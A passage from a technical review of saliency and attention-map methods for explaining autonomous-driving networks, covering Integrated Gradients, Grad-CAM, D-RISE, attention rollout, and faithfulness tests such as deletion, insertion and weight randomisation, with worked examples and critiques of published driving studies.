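| LRP, γ = 1 | 0 or 0.44 | 0 or 0.44 | 0 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Single-patch occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | one run per patch position |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | thousands of runs |

These numbers differ because the methods measure different things. The zero gradient is correct, because fading the marking slightly would not change the steering. The zero from single-patch occlusion is also correct, and an engineer can use it to infer that the car can cope with a stretch of road where the paint has worn away. Integrated Gradients divides the credit for the steering among everything that differs from the baseline. A blank gradient map therefore does not prove that the network ignored the lane marking.

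Two methods that each divide the whole output among the inputs can also disagree. Suppose a planner sets its speed to the lower of two limits, 1 because of the car ahead and 3 because of a bend, and the baseline is zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues work through this function, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the car ahead, because its limit is the lower one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each limit half, because the speed stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients, their own method, on other grounds but concede that the choice between these results is "somewhat subjective".

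### Steering has a direction and needs a reference

Most of these methods were first developed for image classifiers, where a higher score for "dog" means more evidence of a dog. A steering output represents a direction instead. PilotNet's output increases towards the right, so the image regions that raise it are those that push the car to the right. Grad-CAM's last step keeps only the regions that raise the output. An unmodified Grad-CAM map of a left turn would therefore show the evidence against the turn, and the user has to reverse the sign of the output first to see the evidence for it.

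In *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, a programming tutorial on notebook.community, a toy car's network outputs −0.93, a left turn. The tutorial draws separate maps of what would increase this output, what would decrease it, and what maintains it. For the third map, the software inverts the gradients so that the smallest ones look brightest. The software's documentation, *What is Saliency?*, recommends this for showing what contributed to the predicted output.

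The third map doesn't do that. In the bend example, the marking, the kerb and the sky all have a gradient of zero, so all three would be equally bright. The gradient is small both at a cue that fully determines the output and at a place that has no effect on it.

The toy car's "maintain" map highlighted some objects at the right of the room, and the tutorial's author guessed that these objects were making the car turn left. He erased the lane marker from the picture, the output became −0.9986, a left turn, and he took this as confirmation. But the edit shows only that the car doesn't need the marker to turn left in this picture. A network that always turned left would have passed the same test. Erasing the objects, with and without the marker in place, would have tested his guess.

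*BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, drops the sign by using absolute scores whenever a model predicts a quantity, because positive and negative contributions can both bring the prediction closer to its target. Applied to steering, this gives a single map of what influenced the output, but a viewer can no longer tell whether an object, such as a parked car or a kerb, pushed the path left or right.

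Grad-CAM has a further problem with steering because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. Suppose a feature map responds to lane markings, and the fully connected layers steer right when the left marking comes close and left when the right marking does. The gradients might be +0.4 on one side and −0.4 on the other. Their average is zero, so the feature map disappears from the result even though the car steers by it. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to a steering network but followed the gradients back to the image. Its maps highlighted fences in one scene, road lines in two others, and elsewhere a vehicle, the edge of a sidewalk or the road itself, but they do not separate left from right.

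The user also has to decide what to compare the output with. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. If the user asks why the price is 1,100 and not zero, both bidders get roughly half the credit, since either bid alone would have raised it well above zero. If the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, the user asks why the price is 1,100 and not 1,000, and only the higher bidder gets credit.

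The same thing can happen on a long bend. Suppose the car has been holding a 1/r of 0.010 per metre and increases it to 0.012 to keep clear of a cyclist. A map that explains the departure from straight will mostly mark the lane lines, which account for most of the 0.012. An engineer who wants to know about the last 0.002 needs a map that explains the departure from 0.010. With Integrated Gradients, one could use a baseline image for which the network outputs 0.010, such as a frame from a second earlier. The scores would then add up to 0.002 per metre. Simply subtracting 0.010 from the output would not be enough, because a constant leaves every gradient unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues warn that many inputs can give the same reference value and that the choice of one may bias the result. Averaging over several reference inputs reduces the bias but takes more computation.

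### Detectors need one map per box

Grad-CAM works poorly when a map has to explain a single detected box. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tried it on two detectors they had trained on driving images, and many of the highlighted areas had little to do with the detected objects. They attribute this to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients. The gradients of one car's score indicate where that car is, but the averaged weight applies to the whole feature map, so other cars with similar features can be highlighted too. They got object-specific maps by leaving the gradients unaveraged, a variant they call FullGrad-CAM.

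Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE instead and called the result D-RISE. To explain the box around a pedestrian, D-RISE first makes 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, of which about half stay visible. The method enlarges the grid with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount, then runs the detector on every masked image. The detector returns many proposed boxes each time, and the method compares each proposal $j$ with the target box $t$:

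$$s(t, j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j .$$

The first factor is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The second compares their class probabilities and is 1 when these match perfectly. The third is the detector's confidence that the proposal contains any object, and is left out for detectors that don't report it. The mask's weight is the highest similarity among the proposals, and the map is the weighted sum of all the masks.

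Because the three factors multiply, a mask gets a low weight if any one of them is low. If a mask hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector may still label her a person with high confidence but draw a box around only her upper body. The shared area may then be only half, so the similarity falls to about 0.5 and her legs gain importance. A map of the label's score alone would miss this effect on the box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) names this as the main difference between D-RISE and plain RISE, which can explain a detector's label but not the position of its box.

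The same 5,000 detector runs are used to make the maps for every box in the image, so a street with nine cars needs no more runs than a street with one. On a 2017-era graphics card, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, a fast detector, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, a slower one. That is acceptable for studying a fault offline but much too slow for use in a moving car.

An engineer can also draw the target box by hand around a pedestrian the detector missed, and compute which visible regions brought the detector closest to finding her. Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient methods cannot do this because they have no output to start from. That may be slightly too strong, since detectors discard many weak proposals and one of those might cover the pedestrian, but D-RISE doesn't depend on that. D-RISE is weaker in crowds, because if two pedestrians walk side by side and a mask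 hides the target, her neighbour's box may overlap the target box enough to keep the similarity well above zero.

The maps often extend beyond the box. In everyday photographs, D-RISE maps showed that a detector used the poles to find skis, and a tap to find the sink beneath it. Fine detail is harder to get. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, says RISE's soft masks produce "smooth, noise-free saliency maps", but Petsiuk and colleagues saw more speckles when they used a finer grid, and Liu and colleagues report noisy backgrounds. Near and distant cars differ greatly in size in road images, so no single grid suits both.

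### A planned path from six cameras

All of these methods explain a single number. For a planner's path, Yang and colleagues chose the distance between the original path and the path planned after the image is altered. This distance suits masking methods because it covers the whole path, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the altered path is slower or faster. It is also useless for a plain gradient map, because the squared distance is at its minimum of zero for the unaltered image, so its gradient is zero for every pixel.

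The distance also gives more weight to the far end of the path. Suppose a planner outputs six positions at half-second intervals, and hiding a traffic light raises the planned speed by one metre per second. The first position then moves by 0.5 metres and the last by 3 metres, so the last accounts for about 40 per cent of the squared distance and the first for about 1 per cent. A region that affects only the next half second, where a collision would be hardest to avoid, may therefore look unimportant.

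To turn this distance into a map, Yang and colleagues first divide each image into small regions of similar colour, then pool the regions of all six cameras into one set, $V$. For any selection $S$ of regions they run the planner twice, once with only $S$ visible and once with only $S$ hidden, and compare both paths with the original path $\hat{y}$:

$$F(S) = -\lambda_1 \|\hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\| + \lambda_2 \|\hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y}\| .$$

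The first term is best when the selected regions are enough to reproduce the path. The second is large when the planner cannot keep to the path without them. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. The search starts with no regions selected and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ the most. A region's score is the amount it raises $F$ when it is added.

This handles the redundant cues well. With both constants at 1, $F$ is −1 when nothing is selected. Adding the lane marking raises it to 0, because the marking alone reproduces the output. Then adding the kerb raises it to 1, because hiding both destroys the output. Each cue therefore scores 1, and the sky scores 0. Both terms are needed. If $F$ had only the first term, the kerb would score 0 once the search had picked the marking. With only the second, no single region would raise $F$ at the first step, so the search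 could pick the sky first.

Testing every region at every step would mean running these large planners too many times, so Yang and colleagues merge neighbouring regions into groups, rank the groups, and then rank the regions inside each group. One map still took 174 seconds for GenAD, 268 seconds for BridgeAD and about 21 minutes for UniAD. RISE took somewhat longer on each planner, and a full search without grouping took nearly two hours on UniAD. They acknowledge that the method cannot monitor a car in real time.

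Searching all the cameras jointly matters where their views overlap. A truck at the edge of the front image may also appear in the front-left image, and the two views can be redundant cues. Masking one camera at a time could then show no effect from either view, while the joint search can select both.

### Video, vehicle data, bird's-eye views and lidar

In video input, the same object appears in several frames. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a planner that receives the current frame and seven earlier ones from each of six cameras, at half-second intervals. With one larger front image, that makes 49 images and about 13.6 million pixels. A masking test would have to cover a pedestrian in all eight frames, because covering her only in the current one leaves her visible in the others. One backward pass produces gradients for every frame, but someone then has to interpret dozens of maps. *Self-Driving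 Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) computed gradient maps for a video-based steering network and merged those of one clip into a single image. The highlighted areas changed from frame to frame, which the paper took as a sign that the network uses the changes between frames. That may be so, but plain gradients are often noisy, and noise would also make the highlights change.

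Some planners also take inputs that are not pictures of the scene. The AutoE2E planner gets map layers, the selected route and 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion. *MAP* (2025), another planner, receives the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a driving command. A heat map over the camera images cannot show the influence of any of these. If the car is already going straight at a steady speed, its recent motion may be enough for the planner to predict more of the same without using the road in the images. Hiding the road then changes little, and the saliency map looks weak or random, although the planner might depend on the road if the motion data were missing. Integrated Gradients can include the speed and the route among its inputs and give each a score, if the user can choose a sensible baseline for them. Zero speed, for example, is hardly a neutral baseline, because it is a real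 driving situation.

Many planners also project the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features laid out over the ground around the car. *InsightDrive* (2025) calls this projection a crucial step. A Grad-CAM map computed on the grid would show which places on the ground mattered, which is convenient because the planned path lies on the same ground. But a cell may combine features from two cameras and, in the AutoE2E planner, from eight moments spanning 3.5 seconds. A bright cell ten metres ahead could reflect what is there now or what was there three seconds ago. To find out, one would have to continue the gradient calculation back through the projection to the individual images, or mask the images.

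A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with three coordinates. The gradient for a point shows how the output would change if the point moved slightly, not how it would change if the point were absent. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all coordinates at zero would start with every point inside the sensor and move them all outwards together, through scenes that no sensor would record. Masking can delete the points on a parked car, which seems more natural but leaves a hole where a real scan without the car would have recorded the road or a wall behind it. The planner may be responding partly to that hole. A fairer test would fill in the points that the sensor would have recorded without the car, which requires knowing what was behind it.

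## Do attention weights show which parts of the scene a driving network uses?

Drawing an attention map doesn't require choosing a baseline or a mask, because the driving network computes the weights itself. But a weight shows only what proportion of a location's features the network passes on, not how large those features are.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Most recent planners are transformers, which apply the formula for Kim and Canny's attention weights, called a softmax, to tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents one part of the input, such as an image patch or a vehicle. When one token collects information from the others, the weight of token $i$ and the result $z$ are

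$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The query $q$ comes from the token that collects the information, and the key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ come from token $i$. The query and key both have length $d$. The query and keys determine the attention weights, and the value is what the layer passes on. Different trained parameters produce the key and the value, so a token can match the query closely and still pass on almost nothing.

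Suppose the later layers turn each value into a single number, called its projected value, and the steering command is the weighted sum of these numbers.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Projected value | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to the sum | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Change in the sum if the location is deleted | +1.52 | −0.38 |

Location 1 would be bright on the attention map and location 2 dim, but location 2 supplies 0.40 of the total of 0.48, or 83%, with a fifth of the weight.

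The result in the last row is different because the softmax redistributes the weight when a location is deleted. Deleting location 1 gives location 2 all the weight and raises the sum to 2.0, while deleting location 2 lowers the sum to 0.1. By this measure location 1 matters more, but only because its weight reduces the contribution of location 2. Both measures depend on the projected values, which an attention map doesn't show.

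A region may influence the network's output even if its attention weight is zero. In *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020) trained a steering network that divides the image into 48 overlapping regions. One layer computes all the weights from the combined features of all 48 regions, so a region can get no weight itself and still change the weights of the others. If such a region caused the weights in the table to be swapped, the sum would rise from 0.48 to 1.62.

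The network seems to depend on this joint calculation. When Cultrera and colleagues computed each region's score from its own features alone, the success rate on simulated routes with a turn fell from 97% to 47%. They attribute the drop to the network no longer having information about where each region was in the image. Some of the information needed for steering must therefore reach the later layers through the pattern of weights, which every region helps determine.

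Features can also contain information from elsewhere in the scene before the attention stage weights them. Each cell of Kim and Canny's 10-by-20 grid covers 8 by 8 pixels of the displayed image. But their network uses PilotNet's convolutional layers, so the features in a cell depend on a patch 61 pixels across, about three quarters of the image's height. The features in a bright cell on the verge may therefore come from the lane marking beside it. Information can spread further in a transformer, where after one layer a car's token can already contain information about a pedestrian on the other side of the road.

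Transformers also have residual paths, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the attention stage. If the residual path contributed 5 to the steering command in the example, the two locations would account for less than a tenth of the total, but the attention map would look the same.

Finally, a transformer has many sets of attention weights. The planner PlanT 2.0 has eight layers, each with eight attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side), so it computes 64 tables of weights for every scene. Its speed and steering depend on 22 output tokens, so each vehicle has 1,408 relevant weights. Anyone who draws a single map has to decide how to combine them, and averaging can hide a head that depends strongly on one vehicle.

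### Kim and Canny's causal filter

In their masking test, Kim and Canny draw 500 random points on the enlarged and blurred attention map, with more points where the attention is higher. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. It also uses time as a third dimension, so a cluster can follow an object through several frames. Kim and Canny then draw the tightest convex outline around each cluster, set all the pixels inside it to zero and run the network again to decide whether the region stays on the map.

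In the Comma.ai data, about seven hours of highway and city driving, 62% of the attended regions had no effect on the network's output. In about an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre (HCE), 58% had no effect. Kim and Canny call these regions spurious, although the term "spurious cue" refers to something that does influence the output. The percentages count regions regardless of how much attention each receives, so a map with one large region on the road and two small ones in the trees could be two-thirds spurious even if most of the attention weight was on the road.

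This is direct evidence from driving that raw attention maps mark many places that don't affect steering. The exact percentages are less certain, partly because the paper's introduction describes setting attention weights to zero, while its method section describes setting pixels to zero. Setting a weight to zero removes only that location's contribution. Setting pixels to zero also changes the scores, and therefore the weights of the remaining locations, and it adds a black polygon unlike anything in the training data.

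The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as an effect. The introduction refers to the effect on the network's output, but the method measures a decrease in prediction performance, meaning a larger error relative to the human driver. Suppose the driver steered 2 degrees and the network predicted 3, but masking a bush changes the prediction to 2. Masking the bush changes the output by 1 degree but makes the prediction more accurate, so a filter that looks only for worse predictions would remove the bush from the map. The paper also gives no threshold for how large an effect has to be.

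Another problem is that the filter masks one region at a time, so it discards redundant cues, such as a lane marking and a kerb that are each enough to steer by. Some of the 62% may therefore have mattered in combination. Kim and Canny could have checked whether the steering stayed the same with all the discarded regions masked at once, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The unfiltered maps also depend on a training setting. Kim and Canny trained three versions of the network with different strengths of a penalty that encourages it to spread its attention over more of the image. A stronger penalty gave visibly wider maps, while the average steering error on new Comma.ai data stayed between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees. The maps alone cannot show whether the three networks used different parts of the road, or used much the same parts and passed on different amounts of irrelevant background.

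### Waymo's attentional bottleneck

Waymo's researchers tried to get cleaner attention maps by changing the network. Their planner, ChauffeurNet, takes a top-down drawing of the surroundings instead of camera images, and predicts ten future positions of the car. A separate perception system produces the drawing, with the road, traffic lights, vehicles and route in separate layers. Ordinary attention had given vague maps and moved the predicted positions further from the recorded ones.

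*Attentional Bottleneck* describes a design that leaves less room for irrelevant features. The network multiplies the features in each cell of a 50-by-50 grid by its attention weight, attaches a code for the cell's position and condenses all the cells into a single vector. The path has to depend on that vector, so the weights should favor the most useful features. The compression preserved detailed information such as lane geometry poorly, so a second branch gave the planner direct access to it. The resulting maps were much sparser than before, and the predictions were slightly better than those of the planner without attention.

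The researchers measured sparseness by the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$. For 2,500 cells, this ranges from 0, when one cell has all the weight, to about 7.8, when all cells have the same weight. They argue that attention has to be sparse to be easy to interpret, which is reasonable, but a map that is easy to interpret can still be wrong. For example, a map that put all its weight on one cell of an irrelevant parked car would have an entropy of 0.

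The second branch makes the maps harder to trust as explanations. On curved roads, the maps highlight the contours of the road, but the planner also receives the road layout directly, so it might follow the curve equally well without the highlighted features. The paper raises the same objection to an earlier design that gave the network the whole scene as an additional input, warning that this "may compromise the causality of the attention". Waymo's design still has this problem, but only for the road layout and similar inputs.

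Information about vehicles has to go through the bottleneck, so there is more reason to trust the map there, but it may still show the wrong location. Letting the attention stage take in a wider area around each cell improved the predictions, but the network then tended to put weight on the spaces between objects, presumably because the features there contained information about the objects nearby. Adding the position code moved the weights back towards the objects but slightly reduced accuracy.

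The paper's counterfactual experiments come closest to a test of faithfulness. When the researchers removed the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign, and when they turned red lights green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. They conclude that the model focuses on the correct cues. However, the attention almost had to move in the first experiment, because the vehicles were gone. A stronger test would have removed the stop sign, then an object that received little attention, and compared how each removal changed the path. This would have been easy because the input was drawn.

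Without such a test, the researchers could not explain the maps that looked wrong. In some, the oncoming lanes are dark as the car approaches an intersection. The researchers write that either the planner did not take the lanes into account or the map failed to show that it had. To help tell a dangerous fault in the planner from a fault in the map, they could have placed a car in the oncoming lane and checked whether the planned path changed.

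### The dispute in language research

Language model researchers have argued about attention in more depth. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that give each word an attention weight. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they left the word out. According to the review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found no consistent correlation with either.

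Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same. They found many such weights. If very different attention maps can produce nearly the same prediction, it is hard to argue that one of them is the reason for it.

Neither result is conclusive. Jain and Wallace call the gradient and leave-one-out measures insufficient for interpreting a model. Both measures are zero for redundant cues, so an attention map that marked those cues would differ from the measures and be more informative. Alternative weights can also leave a map's meaning unchanged. If two cells cover the same lorry and pass on the same features, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output, and a viewer would see the lorry marked either way.

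In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Larger weights sometimes had larger effects, but in many cases gradients predicted the effect of altering a weight better than the weight's size did. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of a part of the input but is not a fail-safe indicator.

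According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the critics in 2019 that the earlier experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests to establish when it can serve as one. In one test, they successfully trained models to produce alternative weights, which suggests that attention is not always faithful. Their reply is therefore better read as a call to test each case than as a general defence of attention maps.

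This dispute reached driving research mostly through citations. Omeiza and colleagues report in their survey that Jain and Wallace argued against attention as explanation and that Wiegreffe and Pinter "disproved this claim". "Disproved" is too strong, given what Wiegreffe and Pinter's own test found. The survey adds no driving experiment to support either side. *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) also mentions the dispute but still treats features with high weights as decisive for the network's choice of action.

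Text classifiers are a weak basis for conclusions about driving. Most of the classifiers in the dispute had a single attention stage and took words as input, which are easier to remove cleanly than parts of a street. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) is closer to driving, since it compared attention weights with gradient-based importance on 10,000 test images and found only weak agreement in most cases. The early evidence from driving was Kim and Canny's filter, which predates the dispute by two years. It supports the general warning about attention weights but doesn't measure their correlation with importance.

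### Attention rollout and gradient weighting

Attention rollout is an attempt to deal with mixing, residual paths and multiple layers. It averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights $A^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual path, and multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(L)} + I\big)\cdots \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(2)} + I\big)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(1)} + I\big).$$

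The halves keep each row's sum at one.

Suppose a planner has two layers. In the first, the car's token puts a weight of 0.9 on a pedestrian's token and 0.1 on itself, while every other token puts all its weight on itself. In the second, the token that produces the path puts 0.9 on the car's token and 0.1 on the pedestrian's. A map of the last layer would make the car look nine times as important as the pedestrian. Rollout combines both layers. In each one, it halves every token's attention weights and adds 0.5 to the token's weight on itself, so after the first layer it counts the car's token as 0.55 car and 0.45 pedestrian. The car's final score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.55, and the pedestrian's is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1). Both are about 0.25.

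Rollout still uses only weights. With a single layer and the values from the first example, it gives the two locations 0.4 and 0.1, the same four-to-one ratio as before, even though location 2 supplies 83% of the sum. It also counts the residual path and the attention stage equally in every layer, whatever their actual sizes.

Gradient-weighted attention accounts for the values, which the weights alone leave out, by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, $\alpha_i\, \partial y/\partial \alpha_i$. In the first example the gradients are the projected values, 0.1 and 2.0, so the products, 0.08 and 0.40, equal the contributions. Serrano and Smith's results are a reason to expect gradients to help somewhat in real networks too.

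But the products are still zero wherever the output has levelled off. Some versions also discard negative products before combining the layers, which causes the same problem for steering as Grad-CAM's last step. The method also needs a backward pass, so producing the map takes more computation than driving alone.

### Testing attention in a transformer planner

The original *PlanT* (2022) planner receives a list of vehicles instead of an image. *PlanT* ranked the vehicles by their attention weights, summed over all layers and heads, then showed only the top-ranked one to a rule-based driving program. The program still achieved 96.82% of its usual driving score. In one scene, the top-ranked vehicle was a slow one behind two nearby vehicles that were moving away quickly, and the car would have hit it without braking. In another, a vehicle close behind the car ranked highest instead of the one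 that mattered.

This experiment shows that attention usually identifies a vehicle that a good driver needs to know about. But a different program did the driving, so the experiment doesn't show that PlanT's own path depends on that vehicle.

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested the planner PlanT 2.0 itself by removing one object at a time in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recording how much the planned speed and path changed. An object counted as relevant if removing it changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They chose these thresholds because reordering the list of objects can also change the plan, and 99% of their reorderings changed it by no more than these amounts.

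They compared this reference with three attention scores: the weights of the last layer, the sum over all layers and heads, and rollout. They ranked the objects by each score and counted those above the first sharp drop as relevant according to attention. Requiring a smaller drop finds more of the relevant objects but also gives more false alarms.

The last layer did worst throughout, which fits the example of the car and the pedestrian. Summing the weights found more relevant objects than rollout did, but also marked more irrelevant ones. Rollout gives higher scores to objects with high weights in many layers, so it can miss an object whose influence is concentrated in a few heads. No score found every relevant object. The best results for the summed weights were as follows.

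| Scene | Found when one object is relevant | Found when two are relevant | Correct when attention picks one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The first two columns of results use a small required drop and the last column uses a large one, so no single setting achieves all of these figures. When two objects are relevant, finding about 48% of them is roughly what a method would achieve by always finding one and missing the other. In one intersection scene, the score picks out a vehicle ahead that is leaving the junction and misses the one about to cross the car's path.

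Lusvarghi and Gozalvez think that attention in PlanT 2.0 mostly picks out the object directly ahead. This could be because the network was trained to imitate a rule-based program that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. On a single-lane road, attention picks out nearly every relevant object, but also vehicles ahead that are too fast or too far away to matter.

I trust the missed objects more than the false alarms. The test counts an object as irrelevant even if it lowers the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second, which is a real effect. Removing one object at a time also shares a weakness with Kim and Canny's filter. If two stopped cars stand one behind the other, the planner may brake with either one gone, so neither counts as relevant and attention to the nearer one counts as a false alarm. The ranking also compares objects only with each other. If nearly all the attention goes to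 the road and the route, one vehicle can still stand out from the other objects and count as relevant.

Even with these problems, the attention scores failed at intersections, where they did not identify vehicles whose removal substantially changed the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did not test gradient-weighted attention because they compared only scores available while the car drives.

### Vision-language planners

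Many planners from 2025 and 2026 build on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Their developers often present attention maps as evidence that the planner has learned to focus on the right parts of the scene. Developers of some older transformer planners had already displayed attention weights directly to show the most influential tokens. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) gives three examples: TransFuser, InterFuser and ReasonNet.

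Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, describe a planner called XYZ-Drive that uses the next waypoint for its attention queries and image and map patches for the keys and values. They say that this highlights the patches relevant to reaching the waypoint, and they call the resulting driving transparent. They also criticise post-hoc saliency maps for giving users a false sense of security, but they do not test their own attention weights. In their nearest experiment, replacing the attention stage with a simpler way of joining the inputs lowers the success rate from 95% to 92%. This shows that the attention stage helps the car drive, but not that its weights explain the driving. Cultrera and colleagues' simulated success rates, 84% with attention and 69% without, have the same limitation.

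Other developers measure or describe where the attention falls. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) averages the attention from the planned waypoints to the image patches and finds that more falls on traffic-critical objects than in a baseline model. The paper treats this as verification that an extra training stage taught the planner about such objects. *Latent-WAM* (2026) shows attention maps from four driving scenarios and reports more focus on lane markings and drivable areas after a change in training. It also reports that the attention follows the driving intent.

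Both observations could be true of a planner that gives a pedestrian a high attention weight but would plan the same path without her. More attention on important objects is encouraging if attention has already passed a masking test in that planner. Otherwise, it mainly shows that the map resembles what people expect.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a masking test in *VLG-Drive*. Their planner reads a 17-by-30 grid of cells for each of three cameras, and each cell combines features from a vision-language model and a model of the scene's geometry. A narrow band around the recorded driving path covers 2.19% of the cells and gets 12.89% of the attention. To check whether the planner depends on the cells with the most attention, they replaced the features of the top 5% with the same camera's average features and recomputed the planned path.

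| Replaced cells | Average shift of the planned positions |
|---|---|
| 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| 5% chosen at random | 0.066 m |
| 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
| Band around the driving path | 0.414 m |
| Same number of cells as the band, at random | 0.043 m |

Replacing the cells with the most attention had about eleven times the effect of replacing random cells, which is good evidence that the weights identify an influential group. The comparison with the least-attended cells matters less, because the planner uses almost nothing from them and replacing them could hardly have moved the path. The sample was small, though. Zhang and colleagues chose twelve scenes, with one easy, one medium and one difficult scene for each of four route commands.

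These results are compatible with those for PlanT 2.0. Zhang and colleagues replaced about 76 cells together, at the point where the planner reads them, whereas Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed single objects before eight layers of mixing. Attention can show which large group of cells matters and still be a poor guide to which vehicle matters. An engineer who wants to know whether the car reacted to one cyclist needs a reliable guide to individual objects.

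The *VLG-Drive* test also does not show what information the influential cells contain. The vision-language model processes the images together with text giving the route command and the car's recent motion, so its features depend on all of these. A cell that covers the road ahead may change the path because of the road, because of something elsewhere in the image, or because it contains information about how fast the car was already going. Masking the pixels beneath those cells and running the whole system again would help separate these possibilities.

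## How is the faithfulness of a saliency map tested, and what do the tests find for driving networks?

The *VLG-Drive* masking test measured the effect of removing one amount of the input. Researchers more often remove the input gradually, starting with the highest-scoring pixels on the map, and track how the network's output changes. This method works for any saliency map because it needs only a ranking of the pixels and a network to run.

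### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes pixels from the full image in this way, while insertion restores them to an empty or blurred image in the same order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. For a classifier, the results are the areas under two curves:

$$A_{\mathrm{del}} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-a})\,da, \qquad A_{\mathrm{ins}} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+a})\,da .$$

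Here $f$ is the network's confidence in its original answer, $x_{-a}$ is the image without the most salient fraction $a$ of its pixels, and $x_{+a}$ is the empty image with only that fraction restored. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, giving a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

A steering network has no confidence score, so the natural substitute is the average change in the steering angle over $K$ amounts of removal:

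$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|f(x) - f(x_{-a_k})\big| .$$

A larger $D$ is better. Suppose the network steers 10° for the full image and gives the following angles as pixels disappear.

| Pixels removed | Most salient first | Change | Random order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6° | 4° | 9° | 1° |
| 20% | 3° | 7° | 8° | 2° |
| 30% | 2° | 8° | 7° | 3° |
| Mean | | 6.3° | | 2° |

Removing the salient pixels changes the steering about three times as much as removing the same number at random. The random order is an essential control because some networks steer erratically whenever part of the image is missing, and such a network could produce a change of 6.3° with any map. The test should also use the absolute value of the change in steering. If removing a parked car raised the angle from 10° to 18°, the area under the raw output would grow and the map would look bad, even though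 the car influenced the steering.

Deletion and insertion can disagree when cues are redundant. For example, at the bend where either a lane marking or a kerb is enough to steer by, the image might be divided into four equal patches: the marking, the kerb and two patches of sky. Two maps rank the marking first, but one ranks the kerb second and the other ranks it last. Insertion gives both maps a perfect score, even though the second ranks the kerb below the sky, because restoring the marking alone brings the output to its full value. In deletion, the output disappears after two removals with the first map and only after four with the second, so their mean changes are 0.75 and 0.25.

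Different faithfulness measures often give conflicting results, as *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) observes. The paper writes ten of these measures in one notation and proves that one ideal map would do best on all ten. The proof assumes that a single map can match the effect of every possible removal better than any other map does, and redundant cues can make that impossible. On the bend, the marking and the kerb would each need a score of zero, because removing either one alone changes nothing, but their scores would also have to add up to the whole effect of removing both.

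### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the image. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and compared the new maps with the original. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same in these tests, they can't be showing what the network learned.

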